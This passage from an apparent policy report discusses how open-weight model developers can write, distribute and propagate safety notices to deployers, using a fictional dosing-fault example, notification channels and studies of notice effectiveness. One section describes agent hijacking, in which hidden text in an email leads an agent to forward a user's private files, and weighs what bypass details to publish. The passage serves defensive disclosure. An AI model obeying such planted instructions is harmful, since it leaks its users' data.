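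Deployers also need to know how strong the evidence is, since they may have to justify an expensive change. The word "may" could describe a failure in one answer out of ten thousand or one out of three. The warning should give the number of tests and failures, who ran the tests, and whether the developer reproduced the result, which takes only a sentence or two. Wogalter and colleagues note that the source of a warning affects how believable people find it, so a developer's confirmation is particularly valuable when a competitor made the discovery. The warning should state the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the hazard, because a severe hazard can still be uncertain.

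The revision needs a date and a note of what it replaces. Old model cards stay on people's disks, so a deployer who finds two versions should be able to tell which is newer and which statements no longer apply. The EU Code requires a similar record of changes in Model Reports, though deployers don't normally see it.

Developers have asked for some of these parts. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, designed a risk report with the help of 16 developers and a review of earlier research. The report had to identify risks specific to the model, present them clearly, prioritize them, connect them to real uses, and give ways to reduce each one. When 50 developers then assessed a model for use in hiring, 74% preferred this kind of report to a standard model card. The requirements don't include dates or a record of changes, perhaps because the developers were considering a model for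 the first time.

Chae and colleagues offer a much more detailed template for a safety card. It has fields for the card's version, the date of its last update, its next review and a safety contact. Developers record how the model behaved in each test, the size of the test set and the date. They also list what they haven't tested, so readers are less likely to mistake a missing result for a good one. But the template describes the model "at release time", and it has no field for what changed in an update or why. It also has nine sections and dozens of boxes, so a developer could fill it in once, at release, and then add a short entry for each new finding.

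### A worked example

Chae and colleagues give "may generate harmful content" as an example of a disclaimer too vague to use. Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, releases a model called Tern-30B in March 2026 with this phrase as the only statement about risk in its model card. In October, a pharmacist reports that a chatbot built on the model recommended far too much painkiller for a child. Marlow discovers that the model sometimes treats a weight in pounds as kilograms, which makes the dose about 2.2 times too large.

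Marlow could replace the old sentence with this entry at the top of the card:

> **Urgent: overdoses when a child's weight is in pounds**
>
> 9 November 2026. Affects Tern-30B versions 1.0 and 1.1, including Marlow's own 4-bit files.
>
> When someone asks for a medicine dose and gives a child's weight in pounds, the model sometimes treats the number as kilograms. A child who takes that dose could suffer serious poisoning.
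>
> Marlow tested 500 such questions, and 60 answers (12%) gave at least twice the correct dose. With the same weights in kilograms, 5 of 500 did. Marlow knows of no injuries.
>
> If your product answers questions about medicines:
>
> - Switch off dosing answers now.
> - Before you switch them on again, move the calculation to ordinary software and have a pharmacist check it.
> - Don't rely on converting pounds to kilograms, because some errors remain.
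>
> Marlow has not tested other people's derivatives. Assume that they have the same fault until you have tested them.
>
> This entry replaces the sentence "may generate harmful content" in the card of 2 March 2026. Questions: safety@marlow.example

The heading contains the severity, the hazard and the condition, so most readers can decide from it whether to continue. The instructions are in a list because Wogalter and colleagues report that people find information faster in a list than in a paragraph and comply with it more often. The test with kilograms gives the reader a reason to believe the explanation. It also shows why converting the units isn't enough, since an error rate of 1% would still be far too high for children's medicine.

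Marlow is right to mention that it knows of no injuries, but this shouldn't reassure deployers much, since many incidents go unreported. Deleting the old sentence also doesn't mean that the model has no other faults, so Marlow should use the rest of the card to list the other hazards it has tested for and those it hasn't.

Software can't reliably extract the affected versions from a paragraph, so Marlow could add the same information as data fields. The commit hashes here are shortened from forty characters to six.

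```yaml
safety_notices:
  - id: TERN-2026-003
    status: active
    severity: urgent
    published: 2026-11-09
    affected_versions: ["1.0", "1.1"]
    affected_commits: ["3f9c1e", "b07d42"]
    derivatives: untested, assume affected
    conditions: medicine dose requested, child's weight in pounds
    hazard: dose at least twice the correct amount
    tests: 500
    failures: 60
    tested_by: Marlow
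    known_injuries: 0
    action: switch off dosing answers, then calculate outside the model
    replaces: card of 2026-03-02, sentence on harmful content
```

A deployer's software could compare its pinned commit with the affected ones and alert an engineer if it matches one. Inference hosts and modifiers can cite the notice by its identifier instead of copying it. These field names are invented, and the checks would work across many models only if developers and hubs agreed on a common set.

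Security advisories for ordinary software are an obvious template. GitHub's list the affected package, a severity level and whether a fix exists. But they have no field for whether a flaw involves an AI model, according to *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 295 advisories. The field for a fix would also need to change, because for existing copies of a model, precautions matter more than a corrected version.

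### Severity levels and over-warning

Severity levels help only if readers can tell them apart. Wogalter and colleagues report that people generally see DANGER as the most serious signal word and NOTICE as the least, but don't clearly distinguish WARNING from CAUTION. A developer can avoid this problem by using few levels and defining each by what the deployer should do.

| Level | Possible harm under the stated conditions | What an affected deployer should do |
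|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Death, serious injury or very large losses | Take the precaution now, or switch off the function |
| Important | Significant harm that people can usually repair | Take the precaution before the next product update |
| For information | Minor errors or inconvenience | Take it into account when changing the product |

The severity level applies only under the conditions in the notice. Marlow's dosing fault, for example, is urgent for a pharmacy's chatbot but irrelevant to a programming tool. If the developer averaged these into a single rating of "important", it would mislead both deployers.

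Developers may be tempted to choose a level that is too high, to protect themselves if someone later sues, or too low, to protect the model's reputation. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, almost two-thirds of the advisories had one of the top two of four levels, "high" or "critical". Those ratings may well have been right, but a deployer with a long queue of such notices needs another way to decide which to deal with first. If the developer publishes definitions like those in the table, outsiders can at least challenge a rating.

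Wogalter and colleagues explain that the more often people see a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. The same probably happens with model cards. Someone who has read the same paragraph about bias in twenty cards will skip it in the twenty-first, even if the developer has added an important sentence. A new finding therefore needs its own entry above the standard text.

Good headings save time by letting readers dismiss irrelevant notices quickly. Suppose a company runs five models and receives two notices a week about each, or 520 a year, of which only ten affect its products. An engineer who spends ten minutes on every notice will spend about 87 hours a year on them. If clear headings cut that to thirty seconds for each irrelevant notice, the total falls to about six hours. Few engineers would spend ten minutes on every notice for a whole year, so unclear headings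 would soon cause the company to miss some of the ten that matter.

Some warnings also cause people to give up something useful. UNC Lineberger reports that the e-cigarette studies found no side effects of this kind, such as people turning to cigarettes. Deployers may be quicker to switch models, so if Marlow has checked that the fault doesn't affect coding or translation, it should add that to the warning.

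### Correcting or withdrawing a warning

Some warnings will turn out to be wrong. Developers should mark these entries as withdrawn rather than delete them, and add the date, the reason and the new evidence. If a developer deleted the entry, deployers who had acted on it would have no way to find out that they can undo the precaution, and someone with an old copy of the card wouldn't know why the current version doesn't mention the problem. In the data fields, the status would change from "active" to "withdrawn" and the identifier would stay the same. The withdrawn entry can then move to the bottom of the card, so that readers see the current warnings first.

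The new evidence has to be strong enough to overturn the old. Suppose a critic of Marlow's warning asks the model 20 questions with weights in pounds and gets 20 acceptable doses. If the true failure rate were 12%, this would still happen about 8% of the time. But 500 acceptable answers out of 500 in the same conditions would be almost impossible at that rate, and would suggest a true rate below about 0.6%. Marlow would then have to work out why its test had gone wrong.

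The answer may justify narrowing the warning instead of withdrawing it. Perhaps Marlow's testers used an outdated template, and the fault disappears with the correct one. Some deployers will have made the same mistake, so the warning is still true for them. Marlow should add the outdated template to the warning's conditions, explain how to check which template a product uses, and tell everyone else that they can restore the dosing function once they have tested it.

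A developer should also correct a warning that was too weak. If another team finds that the fault affects adults too, Marlow should publish a new entry that names the one it replaces. Readers could easily miss an unmarked edit to the old text, especially if they had decided that the warning about children didn't apply to them.

### Warning deployers without helping attackers

Marlow's dosing warning wouldn't help an attacker, but a warning about agent hijacking might. Suppose tests show that hidden text in an email can make an agent forward its user's private files. Deployers need to know that the attack arrives by email, that it exploits the agent's access to files, and that requiring a person's approval before the agent sends anything would block it. They don't need the hidden text itself, and if the warning leaves it out, an attacker learns only that a well-known type of attack also works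 on this model.

Detailed statistics can help attackers more than developers expect. If a card reports that one way of disguising a request works 60% of the time and four others work less than 5% of the time, an attacker knows which to try first. In the template from Chae and colleagues, developers report the most effective type of bypass and the minimum effort needed to defeat the model's safeguards. These details would help both attackers and people who build filters. A developer could publish the overall success rate and give the breakdown by method to inference hosts.

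*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language model systems, describes a way to divide research material into public and restricted parts. The public part contains cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what the researchers removed. The restricted part contains the full transcripts, which they share in confidence with affected providers and reviewers. They can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint of the restricted files that auditors can later use to check that the files they receive are unchanged.

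This arrangement is harder to use for open weights, because everyone who holds a copy could be an affected provider, and the developer can't easily tell an honest hobbyist from an attacker posing as one. The restricted details would probably go to hosts, large deployers and the makers of popular derivatives.

Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little, since anyone with a private copy of the model can remove its refusals anyway. Secrecy helps more against hijacking, because the attacker targets someone else's system and can't retrain its model. There is therefore more reason to withhold details of a hijacking method, at least until the main hosts and deployers have had time to respond.

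If the developer withholds details, the public notice should mention this and explain who can request them. Otherwise, a deployer may take a short warning as a sign that the evidence is weak.

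## Getting a notice to people who already have the weights

Visitors to the Tern-30B page will see Marlow's dosing notice, but a hospital that downloaded the model in March may never go back there. Marlow could reach the hospital by email if it had an address that someone there still checked. Drug and chemical companies have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Safety letters, recalls and data sheets

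A drug company that learns of a serious new risk may send a safety letter to doctors and pharmacists as well as revising the label. Under an FDA regulation in the US, the envelope should carry the words "IMPORTANT DRUG WARNING" in red if the letter concerns a significant hazard. In the EU, the company first agrees the wording, recipients and timetable with regulators. The company can write to every cardiologist in a country without knowing who has prescribed the drug, because doctors need a licence to practise and are listed in a register, but nobody keeps a similar register of people who run AI models.

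In a recall, the manufacturer instead traces where the product went. Each pack has a batch number, and the manufacturer's sales records show which wholesalers bought that batch. The manufacturer writes to the wholesalers, who write to the pharmacies, and for the most dangerous faults the notice also goes to patients. The FDA also expects the company to plan how to check that recipients got the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the company may contact all of them or only a small sample.

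Developers can't get weights back, but they can copy parts of this process. A commit hash identifies the affected files as precisely as a batch number, and Marlow could phone its ten largest inference hosts to ask what they had done about the notice. The chain of sales records is much harder to copy, because when someone downloads the weights anonymously, the developer sees only that the download count has gone up by one.

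Chemical suppliers give business customers a safety data sheet describing a substance's hazards and the precautions to take. Article 31(9) of REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires suppliers to update the sheet "without delay" when new information on hazards becomes available, and to provide the new version free to everyone they supplied in the preceding twelve months.

According to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on the compilation of safety data sheets* (2020), "provide" means that the supplier has to deliver the sheet. Posting it on a website isn't enough, nor is emailing a link to a general website where customers have to look for it. Most national authorities accept a direct link if it keeps working, requires no login and leads to the right sheet. The supplier still has to tell customers about each update, so editing a model's README.md alone would not meet this standard.

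The revised sheet must have a date, identify the version it replaces and explain what has changed. ECHA suggests a numbering system in which version 1.0 becomes 1.1 after a minor change and 2.0 after a change that suppliers must send out. Marlow could number its cards the same way. A hospital with version 1.2 that saw version 2.0 would then know it had missed an important change.

The twelve-month limit makes sense for a solvent, since most customers will have used it up by then, but model weights can be used indefinitely. Marlow's notice came eight months after release, so the limit would have excluded nobody. If Marlow had found the fault two years after release, it would have excluded everyone who downloaded the model in the first year, although their copies would still give the same dangerous answers. A similar rule for models should have no time limit, or at least a much longer one.

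REACH also treats the public differently from businesses. Under Great Britain's version, *TITLE IV INFORMATION IN THE SUPPLY CHAIN*, which kept most of the EU wording after Brexit, suppliers needn't provide a safety data sheet with products for the general public if they give enough safety information in another form. A developer could similarly concentrate on notifying hospitals and software companies rather than hobbyists, if it could tell which had downloaded the model.

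### Card edits and hub notifications

Some developers keep documentation both with the training code on GitHub and with the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 325 families of language models that use both sites. Changes on GitHub took an average of about 16 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. The average is approximate because the study compared the timing of edits and did not trace each one. A developer who adds a warning should still put it in both places on the same day.

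Hubs can also alert people to changes, but a card edit may not trigger an alert. Hugging Face's *Notifications* describes alerts for new discussions, comments and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository's files. By that description, a direct edit to the card alerts nobody. Marlow should also open a discussion on the model's page, with the notice's heading as its title. By default, everyone who watches Marlow's account will then get an email and an alert on the site.

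Few deployers are likely to be watching for notices. Hugging Face users can watch everything from a developer but not a single model, so someone who wants safety notices about one model also gets strangers' questions about all the others. In *[FEEDBACK] Notifications*, a user describes returning to 909 unread notifications, almost all of them spam, and finding no setting for official announcements only. GitHub gives software developers better tools. They can watch a single repository and, according to Microsoft's *Configure GitHub notifications*, choose to follow events such as releases and security alerts.

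Hugging Face also offers webhooks, which send a message to a deployer's server when a repository changes. A large company could use one to compare each new model card with the old one and show an engineer what changed. But the company has to set this up in advance, and one careful enough to do so would probably have seen the warning anyway.

### Gated downloads as a contact list

An access gate gives the developer a contact list. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the list includes each user's name, email address and date of request. The developer can approve everyone automatically or review each request, and can also ask for other details, such as the user's company, country and intended use. Marlow could have asked whether people planned to use Tern-30B in healthcare and written first to those who said yes.

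Meta gates its Llama models. To get them from the Hugging Face hub, applicants give their information and accept a licence, and Meta's review can take a few days, according to its guide, *Hugging Face*.

The list doesn't record which version each person downloaded or whether they still use the model. Access also belongs to individuals rather than organisations, so a hospital's only contact may be an engineer who has since left. Marlow could reduce this problem by asking for a shared address, such as the security team's.

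Hugging Face has a stronger option, called a reset. It withdraws a user's access, sends an email with a reason of up to 200 characters, and prompts the user to accept the developer's terms again. The heading of Marlow's notice, its identifier and the instruction to switch off dosing answers would fit within that limit. Marlow could also put the warning in the new terms, so people would have to accept it before downloading the model again. But a reset could break any product that downloads the model each time it starts, while copies on people's own disks would keep working. For most warnings, an ordinary email to the people on the list would be better.

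### Hosts, catalogues and automatic checks

Inference hosts know who their customers are because they bill them, so they can email a warning, display one on the model's page or replace the model. DeepInfra, for example, withdrew the image generator *stable-diffusion-v1-5* because few people used it, redirected requests to another model and asked customers to update their code. A host could do the same for safety reasons, although a sudden switch might introduce faults that customers hadn't tested for.

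Cloud companies such as Amazon offer catalogues of models that customers can run in their own accounts. AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* explains how an administrator can stop staff from fine-tuning gated models or give them a private catalogue of selected ones. An administrator who received a warning could therefore stop a whole company from using a model, except for copies staff had downloaded elsewhere.

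Software that loads models could display warnings too. The installer for JavaScript packages already shows users any message that a package's developer has attached. Model-loading software could check the user's commit hash against the data fields in notices like Marlow's. The check would fail on a machine with no internet connection, and engineers may not read the text that scrolls past when a server starts.

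Vulnerability databases work without the developer knowing who has the model. The best known, CVE, gives each publicly reported software flaw an identifier. Companies run scanners that compare these records with an inventory of their software and alert them to any match. For models, a scanner could also calculate a fingerprint of the weights file and look it up in the database. This would recognise an exact copy downloaded through BitTorrent, even if it had a different name and no model card. But it would work only if the deployer scanned its model files and someone had added the fingerprint to the database. It would also miss modified copies, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint.

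| Channel | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Card edit | People who visit the page or download the folder again | Almost everyone who already has a copy |
| Hub discussion | People who watch the developer's account | Other downloaders, and watchers who ignore their alerts |
| Email to a gated list | People who downloaded from the developer's page | People who got copies elsewhere or have changed jobs |
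| Load-time warning | Users whose software checks for notices | Offline machines and older software |
| Vulnerability database | Companies that include models in their scans | Most small deployers, and holders of altered weights |
| Inference host | The host's customers | Everyone who runs the model themselves |
| Cloud catalogue | Customers who run the model through the catalogue | Copies from any other source |

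### Experiments with the owners of vulnerable software

People who receive a warning may still not act on it. Researchers tested whether notices work after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The flaw became public in April 2014, when a fix was already available. Three weeks later, they scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and found 4,648 contact addresses for the networks that ran them. They emailed a random half on 28 April and the other half on 7 May.

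After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those who hadn't yet received an email, so the email persuaded or helped about one in eight contacts. Most contacts never replied, but many of them fixed servers anyway, so not replying didn't mean they had ignored the message. Seventeen of those who replied answered a survey. All seventeen already knew about Heartbleed, but some had missed the servers the researchers found.

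*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested ways of warning network operators about exposed industrial control systems, faulty firewall settings and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. The researchers emailed some operators directly and asked official computer emergency teams to pass on the other warnings. Direct emails worked better. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of operators who had received a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% of those whose warnings were sent to national teams and 1.4% of those whose warnings were sent to the American team. The American figure was no better than for operators who were sent no notice, possibly because the team never forwarded the warnings.

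Even the best emails got no more than 18% of operators to act, and notices about the traffic-flooding problem had no measurable effect. Detailed messages seemed to work faster than short ones, but the difference may have been chance. When the email contained only a summary and a link, about 17% of recipients opened the link, and most of those who opened it still didn't fix the problem. A second email a month later made no difference. Translating messages into German or Dutch didn't help either, and some recipients suspected that a translated email from an American university was a scam.

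Website owners were even harder to reach. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 2,064, or 5.8%, reached the people responsible. About 40% of owners who read a report fixed the problem, which suggests that only about 2% of all reports led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still vulnerable. When researchers later notified the owners of more than 24,000 domains, they also tried social media and phone calls, but found no channel that looked more promising than email.

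*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a more forceful method, in which an internet provider quarantines a vulnerable device until its owner deals with the problem. An inference host could similarly suspend each customer's access to a model until that customer confirms having read a warning. The host should reserve this for urgent hazards, since interrupting a hospital's software could itself harm patients.

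Automated updates require less work from the recipient. Some tools detect that a project uses outdated software and propose the exact change, which a developer can accept with a click. Samim Mirhosseini and Chris Parnin reported in 2017 that projects using such a tool upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without one, although their developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. Mahmoud Alfadel and colleagues found in 2021 that developers accepted about 65% of security updates proposed by GitHub's Dependabot, often within a day. The developers using these tools had chosen them, so they may have been unusually willing to update.

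These experiments probably make warnings about models look more effective than they would be. The researchers could find vulnerable servers by scanning the internet, but nobody can scan private networks for copies of Tern-30B. Most server owners could also install a fix, while Marlow's customers have to change their products. However, a notice from a model's developer may seem more trustworthy than one from an unknown university, especially if recipients can find the same notice on the model's official page.

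The results still suggest some inexpensive improvements. Marlow should write to deployers directly where it can, put the instructions in the email rather than behind a link, and send it from the address given in the model card. If someone doesn't respond, trying another contact at the same company is more likely to work than sending the same person a third email. Marlow could also attach a ready-made change, such as a filter that blocks dosing questions, so that deployers have less work.

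### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and later removed both the model and its card. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train models such as Stable Diffusion, included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, who led the research, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those without safeguards.

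Runway removed the model from Hugging Face eight months later, at the end of August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. A researcher had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available.

The removal took down the model card along with the weights, so Runway lost the one page that thousands of other pages already linked to. People found out what had happened from one another. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of a related model to switch to something else. Almost a year after the removal, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought a licence agreement problem had caused the missing page. Someone replied with a link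 to an unofficial copy.

Volunteers had set up that copy within about ten days of the removal. In January 2025, its *SD v1.5* page on Hugging Face showed 2.98 million downloads for roughly the previous month. The figure was 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. An unknown share of these downloads came from automated systems, but the model was clearly still in wide use.

The volunteers also copied Runway's card and marked their changes in colour. Their version, in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, states that the original is deprecated and that the training data contains "adult material". It doesn't mention the abuse images, which suggests that Runway hadn't added a warning about them to its card before the removal. Another archive supplies a file identical to Runway's original. Its card, in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, gives the file's origin but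 has no section on risks.

Other companies' pages were slow to change. In September 2025, DeepInfra was still displaying text from the original card. In January 2026, Replicate was selling access to the model and referring readers to Runway's deleted page for more information. Xinference's *stable-diffusion-v1.5*, part of the manual for a program that runs models, still listed the deleted page as the model's source in June 2026.

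Runway could have deleted the weights but left the page in place, with a card explaining the Stanford finding and advising people to stop using the model. The links from Replicate and Xinference would then have led to a warning instead of an error message. Hubs could make this the normal way to withdraw a model, for example by replacing the download button with the developer's reasons.

A hub can also ask the people who upload copies to add a warning. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face dealt with GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if its creator added more disclaimers and made it harder for the public to use, but staff later blocked access completely. Hugging Face could similarly have required the volunteers to mention the Stanford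 finding to keep their copy of Stable Diffusion online.

### How far several channels reach together

Developers can overestimate how many deployers a notice reaches if they add up the figures for each channel, because a careful deployer may see the same notice three times. Suppose Tern-30B has 10,000 deployments (all numbers in this example are invented). 4,000 use the model rented from hosts, 3,500 use weights downloaded from Marlow's gated page, and 2,500 use copies or derivatives from elsewhere.

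Of the 3,500 direct downloaders, 1,400 read Marlow's email, 350 see the new card and 175 see the discussion on the hub. These groups overlap. The card and discussion together reach 450 people, but 350 of them have also read the email, so the two add only 100 to the email's total and the three channels reach 1,500.

| Group | Deployments | Read the notice | Read it if there were no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
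| Customers of hosts | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Direct downloaders | 3,500 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Users of other copies | 2,500 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,625 (36%) | 2,575 (26%) |

Marlow should contact the hosts first, because they reach the most people in this example and it doesn't need a gate to do so. The gate adds 1,050 readers. If 40% of them act, the dosing function will be switched off in 420 more deployments, which could matter a great deal if some of those are in hospitals. The card edit adds few readers on its own, but the email, the discussion and the hosts' messages can all link to it.

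A gate could also push people towards ungated copies. If 500 of the 3,500 direct downloaders switched, and were then as hard to reach as other users of copies, the gate would add about 860 readers instead of 1,050. Nearly 2,800 would have to switch before the gate reduced the total number of readers. That is unlikely if people can easily get the model from its developer, but more plausible if the licence is permissive, since anyone could legally publish an ungated copy beside the original.

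### Registration, privacy and openness

Requiring people to register before they download a model may help developers reach them with notices, but it prevents anonymous downloads. If a list of names, employers and intended uses leaked, it could embarrass or endanger the people on it, such as a journalist investigating a government. The list could also help a company find out which of its competitors use its model. Developers could reduce these risks by collecting only email addresses, using them only for safety notices and deleting them on request.

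Reviewing each access request burdens users more than approving requests automatically. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, who gave a Chinese university as their affiliation, asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to an image model for robotics research. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, another rejected applicant, liangzi001, published a name and project details in the hope of getting access. A developer who only wants to send warnings has no reason to review requests, because automatic approval produces the same contact list and gives users the files immediately.

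A voluntary sign-up would protect anonymity better. Marlow could put a box on the model's page where deployers can enter an address for urgent safety notices, without requiring it for download. Fewer people would sign up, and they would tend to be the careful ones who need the warning least. Still, a company that wanted warnings could get them without watching everything on Marlow's account.

Hubs could probably do better than either. A hub has the email addresses of its registered users and could record which of them downloaded each version while logged in. It could then forward a developer's notice to those users without revealing their addresses to the developer. People who wanted to stay anonymous could download without logging in, and others could turn off the notices. The hub would have to limit this service to genuine safety notices, or developers would use it to advertise their next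 model.

This would be a sensible default for most open-weight models, because it would reach many of the people a gated list would reach, with less loss of privacy. A compulsory gate is easier to justify when the developer expects people to use the model in medicine or other high-risk settings, where someone could die because one hospital didn't get the notice.

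## Carrying warnings into fine-tuned, compressed and merged models

In the Tern-30B example, 2,500 deployments used copies or derivatives from someone other than Marlow, and deployers read the dosing notice for only 125 of them. Marlow can't do much about this alone, because modifiers write the model cards that those deployers see.

### What a derivative inherits

Suppose a hobbyist compresses Tern-30B so that it runs on a laptop. The quantisation software rounds each weight to a value that takes up less space and writes the result to a new file. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, so the compressed version keeps most of the original's abilities and very probably still mistakes pounds for kilograms, whether or not the hobbyist knows about the fault. But the software doesn't use README.md, and the new model gets its own folder on the hub, which will contain Marlow's warning only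 if the hobbyist puts it there.

Fine-tuning adjusts the original weights, so faults that the new training examples don't address tend to remain. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, so whoever merges them would have to collect the warnings for each one.

Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". This wording appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, so the training software had probably written it. A short card may be good enough if it links to the parent's, and some of the missing text is probably benchmark scores that no longer apply. But software that fills in a template won't add a warning unless somebody has designed it to.

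Even a conscientious modifier can copy only the warnings that exist at the time. A hobbyist who reproduced Marlow's whole card in April would have got the sentence "may generate harmful content" but not the dosing notice, which came out in November. To add the notice, the hobbyist would have to find it and revise the derivative's card, and anyone who had built on the hobbyist's version would have to do the same.

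### An audit of licence restrictions

Nobody seems to have measured how often risk warnings survive when models are fine-tuned, compressed or merged. In a similar study, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced licence terms that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. They collected 2,142,823 public model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and used data fields, card text and model names to identify 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives.

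A program then looked for restrictions in the licences by searching for words such as "prohibited" near words for particular harms. The researchers checked it against 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% did restrict harmful uses, and it flagged 91% of all the licences with such restrictions.

The researchers started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants over as many as ten derivation steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

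*share retained after n steps = 0.5^(n / 1.31)*

| Derivation steps from the original | Share that still shows a restriction (fitted curve) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 7 | 2% |

The percentages come from the curve rather than from counts at each step, but the curve fits the data closely. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models lost their restrictions at somewhat different rates, but all three families lost most of them.

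Xu and colleagues also measured the auditable share, the share of descendants for which a reader could work out from public information whether a restriction applies. A derivative that openly switches to a permissive licence may still be auditable even though it has lost the restriction, and one that keeps the restriction may not be auditable if the licence of one of its other ancestors is missing. The auditable share was only 0.38 after one step, rose above 0.5 at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 0.26 after six steps and 0.09 after seven.

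The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the point where the auditable share drops to 0.2 or below, and put it at seven steps. That number depends heavily on the cut-off; 0.4 would put the horizon at the first step. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original, so the early losses affect many more people than the drop at step seven.

Merged models pose a further problem because their parents' licences may conflict. Among 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent, modifiers chose a permissive licence in only 6.6% of cases where some parents were restricted and 4.5% where all were. A difference of two to three percentage points remained after several statistical adjustments, though the models' ages may explain part of it. Missing information was a much larger cause of unauditable descendants than conflicting licences were.

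All of these figures are about licences, so applying them to risk warnings is an inference. In particular, 1.31 steps is not a measured half-life for warnings.

Warnings are probably carried over less often than licences, for two reasons. A licence has its own data field, and the researchers counted a recognised licence name there as if the full text were included, whereas a warning takes several sentences. Some licences also require modifiers to pass the terms on, as Google's Gemma licence does by requiring them to give every recipient a copy. Even so, Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, mostly towards fewer restrictions. But a warning doesn't limit what modifiers may legally do, so they have less reason to drop it on purpose.

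### Why software packages keep more of their history

Xu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, to find out whether openness itself causes the loss. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that generally requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. They scored each licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL) and averaged the scores of packages that depended on the originals directly or indirectly.

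The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step. So software lost about as much as models did at the first step, and the two differed only at later steps. The comparison is also loose, because it compares the strictness of a licence with the presence of a restriction.

The likely explanation is that a Python package may not run if its author leaves a required package out of the file the installer reads, whereas a derivative model runs normally even if its card never mentions the parent. A software package also remains a separate item with its own name and version, so a scanner can find a faulty one deep inside a product. Adapters are similar because the user loads the original weights alongside them, but fine-tuned, quantised and merged models usually contain only an altered copy of those weights.

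### Inheritance and mandatory declaration

Xu and colleagues simulated the effects of two rules a hub could use to fill in missing licence information. Under an inheritance rule, a model with no clear licence would take on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Mandatory declaration would apply the same rule and also label models that have nothing to inherit, by default as "restrictive". The table gives the average governance horizon, in derivation steps, for different levels of enforcement.

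| Share of unclear models the hub deals with | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

A variant that let models inherit only when their ancestors agreed did no better than ordinary inheritance. At 75% enforcement, the results ranged from 7 or 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the hub happened to deal with, so the average of 19.8 is at best a rough guide.

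Inheritance does so little because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence. Mandatory declaration gives those models a stated licence, which makes them auditable by definition, but the default may be wrong. A hub could require declarations for warnings too, with a more honest default. Every modifier would have to state whether the derivative has a known fault, has passed a test for it, or is untested, and the hub would mark the model "untested" if the modifier didn't reply.

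### Generic drugs and the duty of sameness

Drug regulators keep warnings on copies by requiring the copy's label to match the original's. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Since 1984, American manufacturers of generics have been able to skip the original's clinical trials if they show that their drug is equivalent and give it the same label. The FDA tells them on its *Generic Drugs* page to update their labels promptly when the original label changes, and offers email alerts about those changes.

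Generic drug manufacturers can't strengthen a warning by themselves, however. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the cases of Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, who had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. The Court cited research in which up to 29% of patients who took the drug for several years developed the disorder. The FDA didn't order a boxed warning against long treatment until 2009.

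The women sued the generic manufacturers under state law for failing to warn them. The manufacturers won by five votes to four. Federal rules prevented them from changing the label first and seeking approval afterwards, as Wyeth could have done with Phenergan. They couldn't send doctors a letter with substantial new warnings either, partly because it would have implied that the generic was more dangerous than the brand. They could only ask the FDA to arrange a change to the brand's label, which they would then copy. If the pharmacists had dispensed the brand, the women could have sued its manufacturer. The Court conceded that this difference "makes little sense" from the women's point of view.

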